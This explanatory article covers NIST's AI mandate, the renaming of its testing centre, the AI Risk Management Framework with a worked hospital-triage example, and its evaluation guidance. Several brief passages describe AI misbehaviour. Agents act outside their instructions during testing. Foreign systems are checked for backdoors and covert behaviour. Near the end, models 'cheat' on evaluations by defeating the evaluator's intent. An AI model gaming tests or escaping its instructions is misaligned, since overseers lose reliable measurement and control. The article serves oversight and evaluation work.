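# NIST's role in US AI safety standards, and the appointment of evaluators to government AI safety posts

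## What is NIST, and why does it have an AI testing centre?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is a measurement and standards agency in the US Department of Commerce. It has no power to regulate, but it writes the main US guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). Since November 2023 it has also housed a small centre that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time), often before their developers release them.

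The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since autumn 2026. It is small, with an allocation of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). People in Washington have nonetheless argued a good deal about who should run it, how close its staff may be to AI companies and to the outside organisations that test their models, and whether Congress should make it permanent.

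### A measurement agency

Most of NIST's work has nothing to do with AI. The agency keeps the official US time with atomic clocks. It has also played a large part in American encryption standards, as The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026) notes. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) lists other services, including instrument calibration, laboratory accreditation and an office of weights and measures. The agency usually summarises its mission, in words reproduced by the research non-profit MITRE, as promoting innovation and competitiveness "by advancing measurement science, standards, and technology". Measurement science here means working out how to measure something so that two people in different places get the same answer.

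One of those services, the sale of standard reference materials, shows how an agency without legal powers can have influence. NIST measures the composition of a batch of material, such as steel, and sells samples of it with a certificate. A laboratory can test a sample on its own instrument, and if the reading differs from the certificate, the instrument is inaccurate. Laboratories usually have no legal obligation to buy the samples, but they do so because their customers, and the other laboratories whose results they have to match, accept NIST's measurements.

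NIST's AI guidance depends on the same kind of acceptance. When the AI RMF came out, the lawyer Andrew Burt told AIwire (2023) that part of its advantage was being "voluntary, not regulatory", and he expected it to set the standard anyway. Bhavin Shah, chief executive of the software company Moveworks, later told a House committee that his company had looked at NIST's AI recommendations and followed many of them, News From The States reported. A regulator can still issue fines after losing public confidence, but companies can stop using NIST's documents and test results if they come to suspect that pressure from a company or a politician shaped them.

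CAISI's access to models also depends on trust. In May 2026 it said that developers frequently gave it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators could assess dangerous capabilities thoroughly. They did this under voluntary agreements, so a company that expected CAISI to leak such a model, or to give its findings to a competitor, would have good reason to decline to share it.

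### Standards, guidelines, evaluations and regulations

People use these four words loosely, and in AI policy the looseness causes real confusion.

A standard is a specification that many parties follow so that their products or measurements fit together. For example, a laptop can connect to another manufacturer's router because both companies built to the same published Wi-Fi specification. Wi-Fi is a voluntary consensus standard, which means that interested parties agreed on it in an open process and that it binds a company only where a law or a contract adopts it. NIST does not issue AI standards of this kind on its own authority, but it takes part in the bodies that do and contributes material to them. One working group of its AI consortium, which is made up of outside organisations that do research with the agency, prepares what NIST calls "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it makes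 as thorough as possible and then submits to the private-sector standards process.

The AI RMF is a guideline, even though the agency that wrote it has "standards" in its name. Like the salt limits in the federal dietary guidelines, it is advice that nobody is legally required to follow. The House's bipartisan AI task force wrote in its 2024 report, quoted by FedScoop, that the framework supplies a theoretical baseline and "is not a standards document".

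An evaluation is a structured test of what something does. The Associated Press compares it to a car crash test, in which officials at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration put dummies in cars, run the cars into walls and measure the effect on the dummies. An AI evaluation might measure whether a model can find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software.

A regulation is a rule that people must obey, such as the requirement that a new car have seat belts. The highway safety agency runs crash tests and also writes regulations, which it confusingly calls "standards". NIST has no power to write regulations for AI, and a bad result in one of the centre's evaluations does not by itself keep a model off the market.

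NIST's work can take on a legal role when others adopt it. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's piece for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes state legislatures that point companies towards the AI RMF or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. In such cases the legal force comes from the state's statute, and NIST's text itself remains voluntary.

### What Congress wrote into law

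NIST's AI mandate comes from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as part of that year's defence authorisation bill and which became law on 1 January 2021. The mandate is in section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. Much in that section depends on whether Congress wrote "shall", which requires NIST to act, or "may", which only permits it to.

Under the "shall" provisions, NIST must advance frameworks, standards and guidelines for AI and take part in developing AI standards. It must also support technical standards and guidelines that promote trustworthy AI systems, and others for testing training data and applications for bias. The director had two years from January 2021 to work with public and private organisations on "a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy artificial intelligence systems", and must update it periodically. NIST published the AI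 RMF in January 2023 to meet that requirement.

Congress required the framework to give common definitions for properties such as explainability, safety, privacy and bias. It must also provide methods for assessing how trustworthy a system is and for reducing its risks, along with case studies of the framework in use. It must not require anyone to use particular technology products. The statute calls the framework voluntary, so NIST cannot make it binding.

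The "may" provisions are closer to what the testing centre does. They allow the director to sign contracts and cooperative research agreements, and to support research on benchmarks, auditing methods, and the safety and robustness of AI systems, including their resistance to attack. An amendment of August 2022 added the power to set up testbeds, controlled environments for examining weaknesses that could make an AI system fail.

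Congress authorised $64 million for this work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7 million in 2025, and the section lists no sums for later years. An authorisation sets only an upper limit on funding. Congress provides the money through separate appropriations, so these figures do not show how much NIST received.

Congress did not create a testing centre in the section. The optional powers include supporting "institutes", which are the grant-funded research institutes covered by another section of the same Act.

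NIST's risk guidance and its testing centre therefore have different legal bases. Congress ordered the guidance. The Act leaves much of the content open, so a president who disliked it could have NIST rewrite much of it, but only Congress can remove the duty to maintain such a framework. The centre exists because a president told the Commerce Department to set it up. A later president or commerce secretary can rename, redirect or close it, subject to any conditions Congress attaches to that year's funding. The Act provides no basis for the centre itself, its mission or its place inside NIST, but the director's optional powers comfortably cover its daily work of running benchmarks and signing research agreements.

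### From AISI to CAISI to CAISSI

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Undertake Key Responsibilities* described the department's role as combining standards and evaluation with reporting requirements and voluntary measures. Two days after signing the order, the president directed the department to establish the AI Safety Institute (AISI), according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *The US Commerce Department is Creating an AI Safety Agency*.

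The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* announced the institute "At the Direction of President Biden". NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* gave its purpose as supporting the duties that the order had assigned to Commerce. Writers often say that the order itself created the institute, which differs slightly from these official accounts, but either way the authority was the president's. NIST was a natural home because it already had a statutory AI mandate and long experience working with companies that took part voluntarily.

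AISI began with a broad mission to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models", according to the announcement reprinted in the radio station WKGC's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). MeriTalk's *NIST to Launch AI Safety Institute* listed standards for testing models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content through watermarks, and test environments for outside researchers. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) added work against algorithmic discrimination and on AI that preserves privacy. NIST also assembled the consortium around the institute, with more than 280 member organisations by its own count. In May 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo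 Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* announced the commerce secretary's plan for a global network of such institutes.

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Within days, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) set out to clear away earlier AI policies. AISI survived the loss of the order whose duties it was meant to support. On 3 June, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that AISI would become CAISI.

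MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* printed CAISI's new task list in full. CAISI would be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would assess foreign AI systems, including for backdoors and other covert behaviour, and represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Watermarking, discrimination and privacy were not on the list.

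Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing the day after the announcement, saw the emphasis move from safety to secure innovation. He found Lutnick's language "somewhat contradictory" because the secretary promised adherence to national security standards but also said those standards would not limit innovators. AISI had never had the power to limit anyone. On testing, Carson is closer to right, since the 2025 list is more explicit about evaluating dangerous capabilities than the 2023 announcement was, and the centre stayed inside NIST. The mission did narrow on the social harms of AI, though the 2020 Act still obliges NIST as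 a whole to support standards for testing bias. In May 2026, NIST also removed the word "safety" from its consortium's name, but it assigned one of the six new task groups to bias and other limitations of generative AI, and restarted another on chemical and biological security.

Because the centre's mission rests on executive direction, its supporters can also disagree about what it should do. At a 2026 House hearing covered by MeriTalk, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who was preparing a bill to codify the centre (write it into statute), called its model evaluations essential to giving regulators in each sector a toolbox. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that Congress should codify the centre, but wanted it to concentrate on "what NIST is really good at", meaning standards. The centre can do both, but it has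 $10 million a year, so it matters which it puts first.

The latest name followed the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. NIST's *Super intelligence* page identifies it as Executive Order 14434. The order, reproduced in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in their communications, websites and policy documents. It gives the new term the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so for now the two terms cover the same systems. The order does not use the term in the usual AI research sense of a system far more capable than any human.

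Statutes and older documents keep their wording. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of the new term and say whether the old one should change, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Until Congress acts on any such proposal, NIST's mandate under the 2020 Act concerns "artificial intelligence". The AI RMF was still on NIST's website under its old name the day after the order.

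By 12 October news reports such as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* were calling the centre CAISSI. Its mission barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in November 2026, lists the same six tasks as the 2025 announcement, nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 text twice names NIST's Information Technology Laboratory as a body the centre should work with, while the 2026 text refers only to "NIST staff" or "NIST organizations". That edit may predate the renaming, and its significance, if any, is unclear. The Pentagon's AI office was similarly renamed under the same order, and ExecutiveGov reported that its programmes and contracts would continue as before.

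The centre also formally remained part of NIST after its name changed. The Associated Press called it an independent division of the Commerce Department in November 2026, but NIST counts it among the units that carry out NIST's work. By that month, officials at the centre had also been asked to report informally to the White House, which made the request itself. The centre continued to work on guidance, and on 24 November it asked for public comment on a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Evaluators use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task when they have an AI system to help them.

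## How does NIST write its AI risk guidance?

NIST usually writes AI guidance by publishing a draft and asking outsiders to critique it. The AI RMF is the best-documented case. NIST kept a public record of each step from its first request for comments to the final text in January 2023.

### Eighteen months of drafts

Congress had ordered the framework in the 2020 Act. NIST began public work on it on 29 July 2021, before it had a draft to show, with a request for information in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It invited anyone to answer its questions and promised a "consensus-driven, open, and collaborative process". The guidance would be voluntary, and Elham Tabassi, who coordinated the agency's AI work, thought people might be more willing to adopt it if they had helped to shape it, according to Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk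 Management Framework* (2021).

The main steps, most of them listed in NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021), were these:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information, with a deadline of 19 August that NIST later moved to 15 September |
| 19–21 October 2021 | First workshop |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper |
| March 2022 | First draft and second workshop, with comments due by 29 April |
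| August 2022 | Second draft, with part of a draft Playbook of suggested actions |
| 18–19 October 2022 | Third workshop |
| 26 January 2023 | Final text, version 1.0 |
| 30 March 2023 | First complete Playbook |

NIST counted about 400 sets of formal comments on the drafts, from more than 240 organisations. It published the final text a little over three weeks after Congress's two-year deadline.

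"Consensus" has a looser meaning here than in a standards body. NIST's staff decided which comments to accept, and no outside group had a vote. The comments are on NIST's website, so readers can compare them with successive drafts. The total of 400 shows that many organisations took part, but not whose suggestions changed the text.

### What makes a system trustworthy

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. The framework is rather abstract because it applies to any sector and any use of AI.

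Suppose a hospital wants to put a chatbot in its emergency department. The chatbot would ask arriving patients about their symptoms and propose one of five urgency levels, a job that triage nurses do now. NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, and each one raises a question for the hospital:

- **Valid and reliable:** does the chatbot propose the right level, and does it do so consistently?
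- **Safe:** could it endanger a patient, for instance by sending someone with a heart attack to the waiting room?
- **Secure and resilient:** can a patient type something that moves him up the queue, and what happens when the system fails?
- **Accountable and transparent:** can patients and nurses find out that software proposed the level, and who answers for it?
- **Explainable and interpretable:** can the nurse see how the system reached "level 3", and does she know what "level 3" means for this patient?
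- **Privacy-enhanced:** who can see what the patient typed?
- **Fair, with harmful bias managed:** does the chatbot work as well for patients who speak little English?

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. A chatbot that often misjudges how urgently patients need care is of no use to a hospital, even if it protects their privacy and its answers can be explained.

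The characteristics can also conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate when data are sparse, and the loss may affect particular groups. The hospital might have few records of patients with a rare disease, and hiding details that could identify those patients might also hide what the chatbot needs to recognise the disease. NIST says analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. It leaves the choice of metrics, and the "precise threshold values for those metrics", to human judgement.

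### The four functions at work in a hospital

The second half of the framework divides the work into four functions. Govern covers the whole organisation and runs through the other three, Map, Measure and Manage, which apply to a particular system. NIST divides the functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each a short statement of something an organisation should have achieved. Map 1.5, for example, reads in full: "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

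The hospital starts with the **Govern** function, which covers its own rules and people. Govern 2.1 calls for documented roles and lines of communication, and Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. The board therefore adopts an AI policy and names the chief medical officer to decide whether the chatbot goes into use. Under Govern 1.6, the hospital adds the chatbot to an inventory of its AI systems. An outside company supplies the chatbot, so the hospital's contract also requires the company to give notice before it changes the underlying model.

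**Map.** Next, the hospital works out what the chatbot is for and what could go wrong. Map 1.1 covers the intended purpose, the setting and the relevant laws. The staff write a two-page statement that limits the chatbot to adults who walk in and excludes anyone who arrives by ambulance. They then list the risks and estimate how likely and how harmful each one is. The worst is that the chatbot rates a patient who needs immediate treatment as able to wait. Another is that busy nurses stop questioning its proposals. NIST warns about this second risk in general terms, noting that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings.

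At this stage the hospital also sets its risk tolerance, as Map 1.5 requires. It decides that, in each major patient group, the chatbot may underrate the urgency of no more than 5% of the patients who need immediate treatment. The doctors choose this number, which the framework does not supply, after looking at how often their own nurses make the same mistake.

**Measure.** The hospital tests the chatbot. Measure 1.1 calls for starting with the most significant risks and documenting any that the organisation cannot measure. Measure 2.3 calls for testing in conditions similar to actual use. NIST also recommends separating the people who build or use a model from those who check it, so the hospital has its own statisticians test the chatbot instead of relying on the vendor's figures. They run it on records of past visits with known outcomes.

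Suppose the chatbot underrates the urgency of 3% of the patients who needed immediate treatment, compared with 4% for the nurses before it. When the statisticians divide the results by language, they find an error rate of 9% among patients who needed an interpreter. They report both the overall rate and the rate for these patients, and state that they could not measure how much nurses would come to depend on the chatbot over a year.

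In the final function, **Manage**, subcategory 1.1 calls for determining whether the system achieves its purpose and "whether its development or deployment should proceed". The chief medical officer approves the chatbot for patients who are fluent in English, on condition that a nurse confirms every proposal, and refuses it for everyone else until the vendor has fixed the problem. She signs a statement of the remaining risks. Manage 2.4 calls for a way to switch off a system that performs badly, so the hospital names the people who may switch it off at any hour. It also starts checking the error rate monthly and logging incidents.

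By the end, the hospital has a policy, an inventory entry, a statement of purpose, a risk list, a test report, a signed decision and a monitoring plan. If a patient later comes to harm, an investigator can see what the hospital knew and who accepted the risk. But the paperwork cannot show that 5% was a sensible limit, because a second hospital could set its limit at 10%, approve the same chatbot for every patient, and produce an equally complete file.

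### What a profile adds

The framework applies to both spam filters and triage chatbots, so it gives little guidance specific to either. NIST provides more specific guidance in profiles, which apply the framework to a particular technology, sector or use.

The best-known profile is the Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as helping organisations identify the risks peculiar to generative AI and proposing actions to manage them. The profile names twelve risks, including "confabulation" (false content that a model presents with confidence), leaks of private data, harmful bias, and help with chemical or biological weapons. It attaches suggested actions to the framework's numbered subcategories. The hospital could look up the subcategories it already uses under Measure and find,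 for instance, advice to check the sources that a model cites.

The profile took just under nine months, half the time that NIST had spent on the framework. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 called for it. NIST asked for information that December and accepted comments until 2 February 2024. NIST (2024) then took comments on a draft until 2 June, alongside three other drafts written under the same order, and published the final version on 26 July. NIST kept the profile on its website after President Trump revoked the order.

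A profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, is at a much earlier stage. NIST released a concept note for it on 7 April 2026. The AI RMF was at that stage in December 2021, thirteen months before NIST published it.

### The revision that the White House ordered

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, named NIST in more than 25 recommended actions. One was to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change".

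The revision has been slow. In a briefing to its outside advisory committee on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead". In late August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, the web edition of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) still carried a notice that a revised version was in progress. Version 1.0 remained the version organisations could download and use.

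Obvious candidates for removal include the 2023 text's recommendation that teams be demographically diverse and its mention of the environmental impact of heavy computing. Misinformation is a larger subject in the Generative AI Profile, under "information integrity", but the instruction names only the framework, so NIST may or may not edit the profile as well.

Bias is harder to remove because the 2020 Act requires the framework to define it. NIST could reword the seventh characteristic, but it could not drop the subject without breaching the Act.

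Under NIST's rules, a minor revision would be numbered 1.1 and a major one 2.0, so the version number will show how NIST classes the changes. Deleting the listed references would not change the four functions, and the hospital could keep nearly all of its paperwork. The origin of the change matters more, because NIST revised the earlier drafts after public comment, whereas this revision began with a political instruction about what to leave out. NIST had planned a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028, and it could still invite comments on the new version. If it does not, users will have less reason to believe that the framework came from an open process.

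### Newer guidance on security and agents

While the revision was pending, NIST did a lot of work on narrower documents, many of them about security. These are often more specific than the AI RMF.

NIST (2025) released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile on 16 December 2025. Despite its name, the document is a profile of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, not of the AI RMF. It covers protecting an organisation's AI systems, using AI to defend its networks, and resisting attackers who use AI.

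NIST is also writing "control overlays", which adapt its long catalogue of security safeguards to particular kinds of AI. An overlay for generative AI might help the hospital's security staff choose safeguards for a chatbot that can read patient records. In May 2026 NIST's security engineering and risk management group was writing the overlays with the centre, then called CAISI, to cover generative AI, predictive AI and agents. Victoria Pillitteri, who manages the group, expected the cybersecurity profile to appear that summer if the agency approved it. She said the administration's "priority is speed", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026).

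Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, such as running programs or sending messages. They raise problems that chatbots do not. A faulty triage chatbot gives bad advice, which a nurse can ignore, but a faulty agent with access to the hospital's booking system could cancel appointments before anyone noticed. By March 2026 NIST had received about 400 submissions on the security of agents, roughly the total number of formal comments on the AI RMF drafts.

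Two documents from autumn 2026 show different ways of consulting people. The first is a draft report on adversarial machine learning, NIST's term for attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. NIST (2026) released it on 9 November, and anyone could comment until 18 December. The report classifies the attacks, concentrating on those against agents. Its main product is a shared vocabulary, which NIST intends other standards and guides to build on.

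The second is a set of ten voluntary practices for developers whose agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The centre, by then called CAISSI, wrote them with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium gave feedback.

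Consulting a task group is faster than waiting for public comments, and its members probably know more than most people about how agents fail. But the group is smaller and likely to include companies that the advice would apply to. The risk of favouring those companies is modest while the practices are voluntary, but it would grow if a law or government contract later made the practices compulsory.

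NIST did consult more widely on AI incidents in general. A workshop on 14 May 2026 drew more than 400 participants, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), and NIST plans to update its main guide to handling computer security incidents as a result. One part of the update would cover cyberattacks on AI systems. A possible second part would cover harm from misuse or malfunction without a break-in, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A mistaken triage decision could fall under that second part.

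### Zero drafts and the route to international standards

Everything described so far is NIST's own guidance. Voluntary consensus standards come from standards bodies, which can be slow, so in March 2025 NIST began a pilot project of "zero drafts" to speed up their work.

NIST says people who work on AI standards had repeatedly told it that they urgently needed some standards and that they needed a wider range of experts to help write them. These goals tend to conflict, since more participants usually means more meetings. NIST therefore consults broadly before the formal process starts. It chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft, revises it, and then submits the result to a standards body as a proposal. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, calls this "pre-standardization" in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*. Organisations can hold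 their own listening sessions for the project, which suits people who have no time to sit on a standards committee.

NIST chose two of the four topics it offered. The first full draft, Amironesei and Dunietz's *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (2026), appeared in July. It contains templates for describing datasets and models, so that buyers can compare products. The hospital could ask two chatbot vendors to fill in the same form. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) gives the comment deadline as 16 September and says the templates could also help organisations that cannot afford to design their own. The other topic is testing and evaluation, for which NIST had published a detailed outline but no full draft by the end of July.

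ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, is also part of one route by which a zero draft could become an international standard. It is the US member of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which develops AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission through the joint committee that produced ISO 42001. American experts would propose the zero draft, and the member countries would vote on whether to start work on it. If they agreed, experts from those countries would negotiate the text and vote again before publication. NIST has not committed the project to this route and could submit a draft to a different standards body.

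NIST would lose control of the text at that point. It expects a standards body would probably change a zero draft during the formal process. Other countries could also change it in ways the US government dislikes. An early, complete draft would still give NIST an advantage, because a committee that starts with a full text tends to argue about that text.

The AI RMF takes its definitions of safety, reliability and risk management from international standards, and NIST publishes "crosswalks" that match the framework's sections to those of other documents. A company that already follows ISO 42001 can use a crosswalk to see how much of the AI RMF it has covered.

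### Why there is no pass mark

The most common complaint about the AI RMF is that it prescribes a process without defining what result is good enough. For example, the two hospitals above both followed the framework, but one accepted twice the error rate of the other.

NIST deliberately wrote a framework that "does not prescribe risk tolerance". One reason it gives is that the acceptable level of risk depends on the use. An error rate of 5% would be excellent in a system that recommends films but might be intolerable in one that sets doses of a dangerous drug, so a single number for all AI would be useless. Another reason is that laws and professional rules already set limits in some sectors, and NIST tells organisations to follow them. Where none exist, it says organisations should define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves.

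NIST's other main reason is that in 2023 it saw no consensus on reliable ways to measure AI risk and trustworthiness. Measurements can be too simple, developers can game them, and laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. If NIST had set a pass mark anyway, developers might have trained their systems to pass the test without making them safer, and customers would have taken the pass as a guarantee.

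These are good reasons for leaving numbers out of a framework that covers every use of AI, but weaker reasons for never setting any. A profile for emergency triage could give a reference value, such as the error rate of experienced nurses, and ask hospitals to explain any decision to accept a worse one. The profile would still be voluntary, but the second hospital would find it harder to hide its choice in well-kept records. The measurement problem should also shrink over time, and it is NIST's job to help with that. So far the agency has kept to its original approach. In the zero draft on testing, it again plans to leave requirements and objectives to each organisation and not to focus on particular methods.

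The framework's one instruction to stop applies when a system presents unacceptable risks, for instance because severe harm is already occurring or "catastrophic risks are present". NIST says that development and deployment should then cease until the organisation can manage those risks. This is a stronger position than some critics acknowledge. But the organisation itself decides whether its risks are unacceptable, and a company racing its competitors has an obvious motive to decide that they are not.

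NIST concedes part of this, stating that using the framework will not by itself give an organisation the right incentives or accountability, and that effective risk management depends on commitment from senior leaders. A hospital can fill in the headings for the four functions mainly to have a document to show its insurer, though one whose board cares about safety will probably get a lot out of them.

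There is very little evidence about the framework's results, and better evidence would help to settle the argument. When NIST launched the framework, it published statements from organisations that had committed to use or promote it, and it later collected examples of use on its website. Some companies, such as Moveworks, have said that they follow many of its recommendations. This shows that people use the framework, or at least say they do, but not that their AI systems cause less harm than they otherwise would have. The 2023 text left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work.

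A useful study would compare the number of AI system failures over a few years at similar organisations that do and do not use the framework. This would be difficult because careful organisations are more likely to adopt the framework, and those that keep good incident logs will appear to have more incidents.

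## How does NIST say an AI model should be evaluated?

The AI RMF's Measure function calls for organisations to test their AI systems but doesn't specify how. NIST has been filling that gap with more technical documents, most of them from the centre. All are voluntary, and by early December 2026 only one of the five below appears to have got past the draft stage.

| Document | Subject | Latest version |
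|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Managing the risk that people misuse powerful models | Second public draft, January 2025; comments closed 15 March 2025 |
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark evaluations of language models | Initial public draft, 30 January 2026; comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| AI 800-3 | Statistical models for analysing results | Published 19 February 2026 |
| AI 200-2 | Designing an assessment for a particular use | Initial public draft, 7 August 2026; comments closed 6 October 2026 |
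| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift | Initial public draft, 24 November 2026; comments open until 22 February 2027 |

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) is for developers whose models could be used for harmful as well as useful ends. It covers all of misuse risk management, including testing. NIST added an appendix on model evaluations after more than 70 experts commented on the first draft of July 2024. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* has no entry after the second comment period closed.

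NIST's draft AI 800-2 is the closest thing to a testing manual. It is mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI and outside evaluation organisations, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and an automated benchmark doesn't need a person to judge each answer. The draft covers, in order, defining objectives, selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

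In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from ten governments including the United States, published *Best Practice* (2026). The guide builds on AI 800-2, still citing the January draft, and adds detail on several of the steps, especially on getting a model to perform at its best.

### Deciding what to measure

The network advises evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they intend to measure before they design anything. For example, whether a new model would help criminals break into company computers is too vague a question to test. An evaluator might instead ask whether the model can write a program that exploits a known flaw in server software when given a description of the flaw.

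The narrower question leaves out a lot, such as finding new flaws and avoiding detection. The network wants evaluators to record these exclusions and to measure component skills separately. With only a combined score, a model that is good at finding flaws but bad at exploiting them could get the same middling result as a model with the opposite strengths.

The network also considers preregistration best practice. Before gaining access to the model, the evaluator documents the experiments, drafts the report of results, and has colleagues approve both. This makes it harder to choose a measure afterwards to make the model look good or dangerous.

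### Choosing or building the tasks

Most evaluators start by looking for an existing benchmark. They should read some of the tasks themselves and work out whether the benchmark measures the chosen ability directly or only something related to it. Difficulty also matters, because a benchmark can't distinguish between the leading models if they all score 98% or if every model fails.

Another weakness of public benchmarks is that their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. A model that has memorised an answer may score well without being able to solve a similar problem. Evaluators can reduce this risk by keeping the test private. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a NIST testbed, opened in July 2026, that keeps its data sequestered and bars participants from training on it. The testbed's first tasks, for models that handle both images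 and text, are in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

The centre also helped the data and evaluation company Scale AI develop DualChem, a private benchmark that Scale released in October 2026. Its 600 chemistry questions cover procedures that could serve good or bad purposes. Experts curated the questions, and people with doctorates reviewed them. A Scale executive told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that it was essential to use questions no model had seen. Because the questions are secret, outsiders cannot look for wrong or ambiguous ones and have to trust whoever wrote the test.

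### Fixing the model's settings and tools

The same model can get quite different scores under different conditions. Evaluators can let it reason for longer, let it run programs, or turn off the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests. Scores can also depend on which company hosts the model, because some hosts run compressed versions or limit how much text the model can take in. The network tells evaluators to record all of these choices.

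It also tells them to score every model by the same criteria, but it is more flexible about prompts and settings. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another, so identical prompts can understate what the second model can do. To estimate the danger from a skilled criminal, an evaluator should adjust the prompts until the model performs well, which the network calls capability elicitation and NIST calls performance optimisation. An evaluator measuring how a product performs for ordinary customers should stay close to how they use it.

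Evaluators who adjust prompts may end up tuning them to the particular questions in the test. The network therefore recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for trying things out, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. It calls mixing up these sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. On a benchmark of 200 tasks, this split leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score, which makes the result much less precise. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with a very large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

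### Running and scoring the test

Evaluators should begin with small runs to catch bugs. They should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record the versions of the model and the evaluation code. If the scores are far from those the developer or other evaluators have published, the host may be running the model incorrectly.

Scoring is simple when a program can check the answer, for instance by testing whether code works. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use a second language model as a judge. The network recommends giving the judge a detailed marking scheme and comparing a sample of its marks with human graders' marks.

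The way evaluators combine repeated attempts can greatly change the result. Suppose a model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. The 97% figure is more relevant to a criminal who can easily keep trying, and the 30% figure to a company that needs the job done properly the first time. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), academics also sent NIST recent research on how dependable agents are from one attempt to the next.

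### Checking for contamination and cheating

A model can also get a high score by finding a shortcut during the test. In December 2025 NIST published an account of such "cheating". NIST uses the word for any solution that defeats the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no explicit rule, because the test then no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to know. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, since a model that does the task as intended can score lower than one that cheats.

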